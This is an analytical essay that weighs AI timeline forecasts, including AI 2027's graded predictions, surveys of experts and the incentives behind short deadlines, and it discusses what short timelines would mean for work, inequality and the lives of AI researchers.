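In the mid-2025 essay *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine, a longtime member of the online rationalist community, suggests that people worried about AI doom should stop and seriously reconsider if 2028 comes and the situation feels basically the same. Valentine compares the proposal to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price. Investors give the order in advance because they may not want to sell when the time comes. Valentine worries that talk of doom resembles a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops. Valentine's parents had heard that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and later lived through alarms about overpopulation, the year 2000 computer bug and the Mayan calendar.

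The first reply to *Consider chilling out in 2028* objected that the date was too early. Most people the commenter knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and about 80% of registered predictions had nothing decisive happening by 2028. An uneventful 2028 would therefore give most of these forecasters no reason to change their minds.

That objection is weaker now that the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. Even so, one miss would be weak evidence, and much weaker than three misses. If a forecaster gives an SAR in 2027 a 60% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%, a miss is only 2.25 times as likely on the sceptic's view.

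A harder problem is that Valentine admits to having no precise definition of "basically the same". AI in late 2026 can already do things it could not do in mid-2025, so the condition has probably failed if it refers to capabilities. But daily life might still look much the same in January 2028, and both sides could then say the test had vindicated them. Valentine also raises the possibility that a warning prevents what it predicts, in which case the warning would be part of the reason for a quiet 2028.

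### Most forecasters expected too little

Todd (2026) scored a different set of forecasts and found the opposite error. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, from October 2026, covers predictions about the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly.

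| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, also well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
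| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misjudged what a steady trend looks like on a benchmark. If scores double at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%, so AI can go from a very low score to a high one in a few doublings.

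These results are good evidence that low forecasts aren't automatically the careful ones, but weaker evidence that the shortest timelines are right. All five measures depended on the same burst of progress, so they are closer to one test than to five, and anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will look accurate after 18 months of it. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result supports a view he already held, though he reports his own misses openly.

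His scoring does not refute Guo either. Superintelligence did not arrive by the earliest predicted dates, but AI still improved faster than most forecasters expected.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, contains many dated predictions that its authors later graded, so readers can follow one team's record. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

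In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. One of these was that AI assistants able to order food or open a spreadsheet would appear in mid-2025 but struggle to win many users.

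The 65% combines very different results. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model actually reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The team also predicted the length of coding tasks AI could complete, but its published graph contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as the team's model implied.

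The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, or a median of 84%, but they thought this was a worse indicator. Although they were grading their own work, they chose the less flattering number. With more data, they revised their figure to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

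A constant pace translates directly into dates. The scenario's takeoff runs from 21 to 33 months after publication, and dividing those numbers by the pace gives the delayed version:

| Pace relative to *AI 2027* | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | End of November 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

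So even the lowest grade would delay superintelligence by only about a year and a half, though this simple calculation assumes that the pace holds. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their own version of the 65% case to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In November they estimated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario, whereas in February they had estimated that it was behind. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly in between, or one of the two estimates is inaccurate.

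### How the team's dates moved

The team forecasts several milestones, which are easy to confuse. The first is the Automated Coder, which a company has reached when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the median dates for this milestone much earlier, and they became earlier again in August.

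| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's median went from nearly four years away to about fifteen months away in less than eight months, whereas in Guo's pattern the deadline would stay the same distance away. The team's dates have also moved later. In 2025 an *AI 2027* author told Valentine that his timelines had lengthened by about a year over the previous year, to a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Readers could predict the next delay and correct for it if a forecaster's dates only ever moved later, but they cannot easily do this when the dates move in both directions.

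The April change had two identifiable causes. First, new measurements of the length of coding tasks AI could complete led Kokotajlo and colleagues to shorten their estimates of its doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Second, Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This second change was a judgement about what the milestone requires, and the prevailing mood can easily influence such judgements.

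Changing a forecast in response to evidence is a good habit, but it doesn't show that the new forecast is accurate. None of these median dates has arrived yet. The ranges are also wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

An SAR is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, since it has to replace researchers as well as programmers. In August Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and by November Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably come in 2027. Kokotajlo's August forecast had given that year for the Automated Coder, so expectations had moved earlier even though 2027 appears in both forecasts.

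### What AI researchers predicted

Most AI researchers never gave an 18-month deadline. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the median expert in an early survey saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, later asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in their 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. Guo's five years include two large surveys in which the central forecast was decades away, so her criticism applies to a vocal minority.

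Survey dates depend on how the questions are asked and how the answers are analysed. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two questions are nearly equivalent. Researchers asked to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years ahead. Others were asked for the probability by fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts also have to make judgements when they fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. A survey date is therefore a rough indication of opinion, and a difference of ten years between two surveys may not mean much.

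Some of these predictions have since turned out to be far too slow. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. He says AI seems to have done this in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He himself had put the chance of a Millennium-level solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%. Even specialists who followed the question disagreed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which a quarter of experts put the chance of such a solution by 2040 at about 81% and another quarter at only 30%.

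LEAP also provides one of the newest large forecasts. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that its median date for AGI was 2050 in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. Its members answered before the September mathematics result and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so their dates may be earlier now. Lee contrasts this forecast with one by the investor Nathan Benaich, who predicted "AGI 2027" in October in his annual *State of AI Report* without defining AGI. Benaich grades his predictions, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the previous year's ten, but to grade this one in 2027 he will first have to decide what he meant by AGI.

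### Benchmarks and social effects

Some of the boldest predictions about how AI would change society have failed, even though its abilities grew faster than most forecasters expected. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions, and by September 2026 it had settled five. The one that came true was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four that failed were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a tiny sample, but three of the four failures are about work, where AI's success depends on employers and customers as well as on the model.

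Most of the forecasters Todd scored expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right, even though they had badly underestimated AI's mathematics scores. Someone who had known those scores in advance and expected mass unemployment to follow at once would have made a worse economic forecast.

Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, thinks that track records favour people with short timelines. In 2021 Kokotajlo correctly predicted that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Bregman contrasts this with the record of the AI critic Ed Zitron. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong. For example, Zitron described Meta in 2024 as "kind of a dying company", but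 its revenue rose 22% the following year.

The comparison is useful against people who dismiss AI altogether, but it pairs an unusually good forecaster with an unusually bad one. Luu had earlier examined the predictions of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found them generally wrong too. Many of Zitron's errors also concern business, so they are weak evidence about sceptics like Ege Erdil, who expects rapid progress but doubts that AI research will keep accelerating itself on a fixed stock of chips.

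There is hardly any track record for the most serious deadlines. Nobody has scored forecasts of the point of no return, and forecasts of extinction can only be scored as wrong, because nobody would be alive to score a correct one. Short-timeline forecasters' success at predicting benchmark results is some reason to listen to them about these events, but it is indirect evidence.

### Who gains from a short deadline?

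Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, advises people who hear an alarming forecast to ask who benefits if others believe it and what data it is based on. She finds it ridiculous that one word from an executive whose company is about to go public can change the whole world's conversation. An investor who thinks a company is about to build the most powerful technology in history will pay more for its shares, even if the forecast is frightening.

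Other critics think AI companies gain politically from predictions of doom. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, considers AI companies deciding how governments regulate them a more immediate danger than rogue machines. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the industry itself has imposed the extinction story.

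These motives are a good reason to check company forecasts against outside evidence, but they don't prove a forecast false. The story also came partly from people with nothing to sell. Bregman notes that when Kokotajlo made his 2021 predictions, he had left a philosophy PhD for a small nonprofit and had no job in the industry. Warnings of doom are also an awkward way to sell a product, since they give governments a reason to restrict it.

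Todd's scores give a rough idea of how large the bias is. Company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, as you'd expect from their incentives, but they were only slightly wrong. Superforecasters and the public, who mostly have no stake in AI companies, were much further off. One likely reason is that insiders see unreleased models and internal results months before anyone else.

Kokotajlo and colleagues handle insiders' claims sensibly. In April, some company researchers they respected were predicting automated AI research even sooner than they themselves did. They gave these predictions limited weight, since many other researchers had longer timelines. If nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so it must count slightly in its favour that some people did. The evidence is weak because people who expect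 AI to succeed soon are more likely to take jobs at AI companies.

Attention is also an incentive, even for forecasters with no shares to sell. In the replies to Valentine, one commenter notes that *AI 2027* had its own website with elaborate animation and someone made a YouTube video about it. Another says that short forecasts spread more easily than long ones for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. This could produce the pattern Guo complains about even if every forecaster were honest and consistent, because the public would keep hearing from whoever had the shortest timeline at the time.

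Todd suggests adjusting company leaders' forecasts because, over the past 18 months, things they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Applying the same adjustment to a two-year deadline gives two to six years, although nobody has yet tested it on forecasts that long.

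## Would human effort stop mattering if the forecasts came true?

Suppose the AI Futures Project is right and some company has a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Jerry Tworek's forecast about research jobs would have come true, if anything a little early. But most people don't do AI research, and nothing would change that day for a nurse, a judge or a plumber. Anyone who concludes that nothing matters still has to show that the effects would reach everyone else quickly and that nobody could influence them in the meantime.

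### Work after the laboratory milestone

Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone a company might reach will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan, who leads a team at Princeton University that evaluates AI agents, gave the talk in July at a leading machine learning conference in Seoul, where many in the audience were worried about their own jobs. He and Sayash Kapoor nevertheless put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. His point is that the effect on work comes last, as it did with electricity. Scientists discovered the principles, engineers then built useful products, and ordinary work changed only as people adopted them.

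Narayanan says his framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. People with short timelines expect that to happen, so the history of electricity cannot settle the dispute. Even if they are right about research, his claim about milestones could still be right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls research "automatable" once AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers do, at the same cost, and adds that companies may go on employing people after that because of regulation or slow adoption. But the word "suddenly" makes Narayanan's claim easier to defend, since it would still be true if most office workers lost their jobs over eight years.

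Mass unemployment requires more than capable AI. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, points out that employers must also prefer AI and lay off many people quickly, and that new jobs must fail to replace the lost ones. Capability is well ahead of adoption. On 220 tasks taken from real occupations, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time. But people did only 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025, according to the figures Benjamin Todd used to score forecasts.

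Some of this delay comes from institutions. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political opposition, and criticizes people for dismissing these with a remark about competitive pressure. Accountability also causes delay. A hospital could buy a system that reads scans better than its staff and still need a doctor to sign the report, because patients and courts want a person to be responsible for mistakes. Tawil expects human checking to matter most in law, medicine and finance, where licensing rules also protect the professionals.

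Human workers still face competitive pressure. Tawil notes that top lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour, which gives their clients a strong reason to accept a cheaper substitute. A firm can keep its senior lawyers for their signatures and stop hiring junior ones. This may already be happening. A Stanford study from November 2025 found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, though economists dispute how much of the fall AI caused. If AI was responsible, young people will feel the effects long before AI can do a whole profession's work.

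### Steps that cannot be hurried

Physical work sets another limit. A ten-year research project might include three years of steps nobody can speed up, such as waiting to see whether a treatment still works after three years. Even if AI did the other seven years' work in an afternoon, the project would still take three years.

Boaz Barak, a professor who also works on alignment at an AI company, gives the general formula in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025). He simplified it from a model by the economist B. Jones. If a fraction ρ of the work cannot be automated and AI does the rest λ times faster, the whole project becomes 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ) times faster. With ρ at 0.3, the overall speed-up cannot exceed about 3.3 times, however good the AI is. The table applies the formula to the ten-year project, and to a version in which someone finds a way to make two of the three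 slow years as easy to speed up as the rest.

| How much faster AI does the other work | Total time with three fixed years | Total time with one fixed year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 10 times | 3.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 100 times | 3.1 years | 1.1 years |
| No limit | 3 years | 1 year |

Once AI is ten times faster, making it a hundred times faster saves less than eight months, while removing two of the fixed years saves nearly 22 months. So as AI improves, the people who run the slow steps, or know how to shorten them, matter more to the result. Barak similarly expects the return on funding human scientists to rise in the coming years.

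Scientists already report something like this. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 of them and found that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Among those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

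The survey recruited respondents through online panels, so it may include too many frequent users of AI. Most respondents also did not report a growing backlog. A growing backlog means that experiments are holding scientists back, but it also gives them more ideas to choose from, so they may now be testing better ones.

The limit depends a lot on the field. Economists working on Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) classified 207,000 research sessions and modelled how much AI could add to scientific output. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that in statistics and computer science, output would be about twice as high with present capabilities and at most 15 to 16 times as high if AI did every step that isn't physical. By Barak's formula, a ceiling of 15 or 16 would mean that only 6 or 7% of the work cannot be automated. These are scenarios based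 on assumptions, and the economists do not offer them as forecasts. Statistics and computer science need little laboratory work, so the ceiling is probably lower in biology.

### Could AI remove the delays?

People who expect fast change make a good point that the three fixed years are fixed only for current methods, and better researchers find better methods. AI could predict which experiments will fail so that nobody runs them, replace some tests with simulations, and design robots to run the others all night. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) suggests prioritizing the simulations that would settle the most later work, even if their own results are of little interest. A project that now needs five experiments in a row might then need two. AI could also write the regulator's paperwork and rebuild a hospital's old software.

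Barak's essay includes a calculation of how fast an industry could be automated, assuming that the share of its tasks AI cannot do halves each time the length of task AI can handle doubles. If that length doubles every six months, the industry goes from half automated to 97% automated in two years. If it doubles every four months, as Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in April, the same change takes sixteen months. Barak calls the assumption extremely aggressive, because it ignores adoption and the automated share of tasks has grown slowly and steadily over the past 80 years. Still, the calculation shows that a two-year transition in some kinds of office work is not absurd.

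The reply is much weaker for physical work. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who has built fully virtual automated laboratories, told Hall that only a limited range of physical experiments can be automated, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder. Existing automated laboratories can also be too expensive to use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same point to AI itself. Manufacturing better chips can only be sped up so far, which slows any self-improvement loop that needs them. Robots could eventually build the factories, but people would still have to build the first robots at the existing pace.

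The reply is also right only if AI research keeps accelerating after people leave it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration to continue without more people or chips. This is equivalent to *k* = 2 in the earlier example of a company working towards a Superhuman AI Researcher. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, so the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, though they see ample evidence that it is getting stronger. They published this in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and relied on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which are weak evidence.

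AI's narrow capabilities could also improve faster than its broad ones. AI could become very good at finding more efficient algorithms while improving much more slowly at the work that most of the economy pays for. AI research would then advance quickly, while a hospital or a building firm might change little.

Even an AI that knows how to remove a delay may need somebody's permission to do it. A regulator can decide that simulations are good enough to replace a trial, and a legislature can decide that a machine may sign a prescription. They may well agree if the benefits are large, but those are human decisions. So during this period at least, some people's choices determine how fast the change comes and who is protected from it. Narayanan, himself an AI researcher, thinks the political backlash against AI will grow if researchers in his field accept the loss of their work without setting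 clear boundaries.

### The permanent underclass

The two-year deadline also appears in arguments about money. Some people fear that those who own little when AI replaces their labour will never catch up. The New Yorker describes this "permanent underclass" as partly an online joke and partly a sincere fear, and quotes a Silicon Valley meme account that gave people two years to create a podcast and escape it.

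*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives the serious version of the argument that human effort would stop mattering. At present, capital needs labour. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls and wages rise. This has tended to limit the inequality that capital accumulation causes. But once robots can also do the hammering, owners can keep adding hammers and robots while the return stays high, and their share of income rises from its historical 20–40% towards 100%.

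Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might reach 0.95 if all income came from capital, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

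The gap could then keep growing, because rich people tend to save more and earn better returns. Suppose one family has 100 times the wealth of another and earns 8% a year, while the poorer family earns 5%. If both reinvest everything, the richer family has about 400 times as much after fifty years. Today a talented child of the poorer family might close some of the gap by earning a high salary. Without wages that would no longer be possible, which is why the underclass would be permanent.

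This is a persuasive account of what would follow from complete automation, but it depends on physical work being automated too. If people are still essential for even a few important goods and services, Trammell and Patel expect demand for their labour to soar, and workers' share of income could rise. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would not be enough, because it could not do physical work such as plumbing. Trammell and Patel don't say when automation will be complete, so anyone who gives a two-year deadline has to forecast progress in robotics as well as in AI research.

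A shrinking share of income need not make people poorer either. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, argues that after AGI labour's share of GDP would converge to zero, while wages would converge to the cost of the computing resources needed to do the same work. That cost could be well above or below present salaries. *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that growth matters as much as the share. If workers now receive 60% of income and the economy grows by 10% a year for ten years, their share could fall to 23% before their total pay dropped below today's level. At 2% growth, it could fall only to 49%. These figures cover all workers combined, so some could lose all their pay even if the total rose.

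In *Open Thread 415*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that human labour will not become obsolete without a radical AI future, and that with one the economy might grow a hundredfold or far more. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he jokes that the worst case would then be owning a moon in a galaxy that belongs to Anthropic's chief executive, who has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. But AI could also replace a lot of labour while growth stays ordinary, which the Marginal Revolution post describes as the hardest case to fix. Even with very high growth, people's comfort would depend on owners choosing to share their wealth or governments making them share it.

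Trammell and Patel agree that governments could prevent the outcome. Unless the rich become unusually generous, they see a global and highly progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way. The tax would probably have to be global because owners could otherwise move their assets. It would be very hard to negotiate, but anyone who calls the underclass "permanent" is predicting that every later attempt will fail too. *against the permanent underclass* points out that industrial workers in the West were once desperately poor and escaped through unions, strikes and politics. The comparison is flawed because a strike works only if the employer needs the workers. Voting can still work when employers don't need them, at least while elections decide who governs.

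The argument also depends on present owners keeping what they own. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* claims that if AI really can replace everyone, neither property nor shares in Anthropic or OpenAI will protect anyone, even billionaires. If so, getting rich in the next two years is pointless for a different reason. Even if property rights survive, Trammell and Patel expect everything to end up with the owners who save and invest most, so someone who made two million dollars by 2028 and lived on it would still fall behind.

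Barak objects to the whole picture. In *You will be OK* he expects progress to be continuous and "jagged", with AI far better at some things than others, so people will be needed for at least several decades. He doubts there will be a single AGI moment, and thinks people may agree that one has happened only six months or a year later, as they do with recessions. A deadline for getting rich makes little sense if nobody can tell when it passes. He also believes AI will probably turn out well for most people or badly for most people, so a private fortune matters less than the meme implies. His economics essay adds that raising growth by 1.2 percentage points would make American public finances sustainable without higher taxes or lower spending. A faster-growing country could afford to support people who lose their jobs, if it chose to.

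Barak admits he is deeply unsure of these predictions. One commenter replied that after some earlier technologies displaced workers, average wages took up to a hundred years to recover. Another said young people were reacting to the uncertainty itself, since experts disagree and most people cannot afford to insure against every outcome. These replies are fair, because an average that recovers after decades does not help someone who needs a first job in 2028. They are good reasons for a safety net, but they do not show that an underclass would be permanent.

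Narayanan worries about how the fear affects people's choices. If AI turns out to amplify people's abilities, those who spent these years chasing wealth will have missed perhaps the best time in history to build skills. He doesn't mention the opposite case, in which someone spends the same years learning a skill that AI then makes worthless. Saving some money and learning useful things protects a person reasonably well in either case.

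### Losing influence later and having none now

If a point of no return were two years away, human decisions could still change the outcome until then. If anything, those decisions would matter more, because nobody could correct them afterwards.

Suppose a government is about to adopt a dangerously weak rule on AI, and later governments would have an 80% chance of fixing it before it did harm. Stopping the rule now would then prevent a 20% chance of harm. If the point of no return comes before any later government can act, the harm would be certain unless someone stopped the rule now, so stopping it would be worth five times as much.

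People might also lose influence over AI gradually, as Zvi Mowshowitz expects. If their influence halved every year, this year's influence would equal that of all later years combined. If it instead stayed steady for twenty years, this year's would be only a twentieth of the total. Some efforts do lose their value under a short deadline. For example, a ten-year programme to train inspectors would produce nobody in time. Deciding how to divide effort between short and long timelines is also difficult.

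Alexander reaches a similar conclusion from the wealth argument. If the next few years are the last chance to become rich, he reasons, they are also the last chance to make a mark, because anyone who could change the world could find somebody to pay them to do it, or not to do it. But a voter can help change a government without being able to sell that power, so people might lose their chance of getting rich and still keep some influence. Alexander also compares the present to the time of Jesus, when a woman who offered him a cloth became St Veronica and is still famous. Her cloth did not change what happened to him, though, and people who fear a point of no return care about affecting the outcome, which is different from being remembered.

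"Nothing matters" would be true of the future of AI only if nobody could change the outcome any longer. It can feel true to an individual much earlier because most people have very little influence over AI companies, but they had just as little before the two-year forecasts. Even if nobody could change the outcome, the claim would not apply to most of life. If people lost control of AI but went on living in comfort, a parent's kindness would matter to a child as much as it does now.

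Extinction would end that too, so the claim is most serious when it is about survival. Barak advises individuals to treat a chance of doom they cannot control in much the same way that people treated nuclear war during the Cold War, and to focus mostly on the futures in which they survive. If the chance of doom is 20%, plans for the other 80% are still worth making. A commenter objected that people rightly guard against risks far below 50%, such as lung cancer. Barak answered that they should take sensible precautions where they have some control, such as wearing seatbelts, and then stop dwelling on the risk. He works on alignment, so he evidently thinks that some people can reduce the danger.

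The published probabilities are more consistent with the view that human effort still matters than with despair. Paul Christiano's estimate of a 10% risk of an AI takeover next year would be terrible odds for any other technology, but it leaves a 90% chance of no takeover. His 50% chance of a disastrous outcome applies if companies move as fast as they can, and people can still decide whether they do.

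## How does the belief change researchers' work and lives?

AI researchers have more say than most people in how fast AI companies move, and some have rearranged their lives around a short timeline. On the technology podcast *No Priors*, the investor Elad Gil described researchers who work 16-hour days and ask whether they should get married, because they expect their work to be useful for only about 18 more months.

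Gil's account is second-hand, and someone who invests in AI start-ups mostly meets unusually ambitious people, so it is poor evidence of how many researchers live this way. The reasoning is easy to follow, though. People who repeat the story sometimes add that each week is 2% of the time these researchers have left, but 18 months is about 78 weeks, so each week is about 1.3%. A week is only about 0.05% of a 40-year career, so to someone who believes in the 18 months, a week's holiday seems to take up about 27 times as large a share of their remaining working time.

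Working longer hours looks like a way to buy some of that time back. If every hour were equally productive, 18 months of work would be worth this much:

| Schedule | Hours a week | Equivalent time at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full-time job | 40 | 1.5 years |
| 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week | 72 | 2.7 years |
| 80-hour week | 80 | 3 years |
| 16 hours a day with no days off | 112 | 4.2 years |

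The last schedule leaves eight hours a day for sleep and everything else, which may be why marriage has become a question.

The meaning of that question depends on what the researchers think will end. If they expect only their usefulness to end, they can work now and marry afterwards, much like the advice Jerry Tworek repeats about resting afterwards. If they expect humanity to die out, they expect no "afterwards" in which to marry. Gil's researchers count *useful* months, so they probably mean the first, which is a reason to postpone a wedding by a year and a half but not to give up on marriage.

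### Pay and custom also lengthen the working week

Very long hours seem to be common in AI. Orosz (2025) reported in *The Pulse #142* that working more than 80 hours a week, including weekends, was becoming the norm at AI start-ups. KQED's *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley* describes how "996", the 72-hour schedule in the table, is spreading in San Francisco. Some employers there require it, and others use it to filter applicants.

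But 996 comes from China's technology companies, and Silicon Valley had a culture of overwork before the pandemic. Orosz expects the extreme hours to continue while AI is "so hot", which is a market explanation. A start-up trying to beat a competitor to launch can demand 80 hours a week from people who have never thought about superintelligence.

The sums of money involved are also very large. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June 2026 to list their shares, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*). Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. At a trillion-dollar valuation, a 0.001% stake is worth $10 million. Employees usually receive such stakes in instalments over several years, so they have a strong reason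 to stay and perform well until the last one arrives, whatever they think about AI timelines.

Hieu Pham, who had previously worked at xAI, left OpenAI after a little over seven months. In NDTV's *OpenAI Employee Quits Due To "Scary" And "Dangerous" Mental Health Toll*, he calls the job "a once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity but says that it burned him out and that he will recover with his family in Vietnam. Raj Dabre, a senior research scientist at Google Research Australia, responded that people at the frontier earn a lot, but that the enormous pressure to perform takes "an insane toll". In NDTV's report, both men blame the work and neither mentions a deadline for humanity, so their statements are good evidence that leading AI companies exhaust people but weak evidence that short timelines are the reason.

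A better test would compare researchers at the same company, with similar pay, who disagree about when AI will automate their work. If those who expect it in 2027 work much longer hours than those who expect it in 2040, the belief probably matters. Even then, some of those working longer hours may have adopted the belief because it makes the hours seem worthwhile.

### What researchers tell Jasmine Sun

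The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at leading AI companies about their beliefs, in off-the-record conversations of about an hour with friends, acquaintances and strangers. In June 2026, she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi about their motives for building a technology that many of them think will cause mass unemployment. Some are hopeful about what AI will do for humanity, some believe it is coming no matter who builds it, and some want to secure their own future in case a "permanent underclass" emerges.

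A short deadline makes each motive more urgent. The benefits seem close, refusing to help seems pointless if somebody else will build AI within months, and the chance to get rich seems to be ending. However, the belief that AI is inevitable does not fit well with working 16-hour days. If AI will arrive at about the same time whatever one researcher does, the extra hours can only affect who builds it, how they build it, or who profits. A researcher who says that AI is inevitable and still works every weekend presumably cares about at least one of these.

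Sun also asked what the researchers would tell an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea what to say. They expected few jobs to be left and thought the teenager would be caught in a painful transition. Sun found broad agreement that AI would displace many workers within a few years, even among people who disagreed about what would happen later.

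Nobody else can check the interviews because they were off the record, and Sun gives no counts. But researchers are probably franker in private than in a company's press releases, and agreement among people with very different politics makes their answer somewhat more credible. Still, the answers are about jobs and do not show that most of these researchers expect superintelligence in two years. Someone who expected AI to automate office work slowly over the 2030s might have just as little to tell a 17-year-old.

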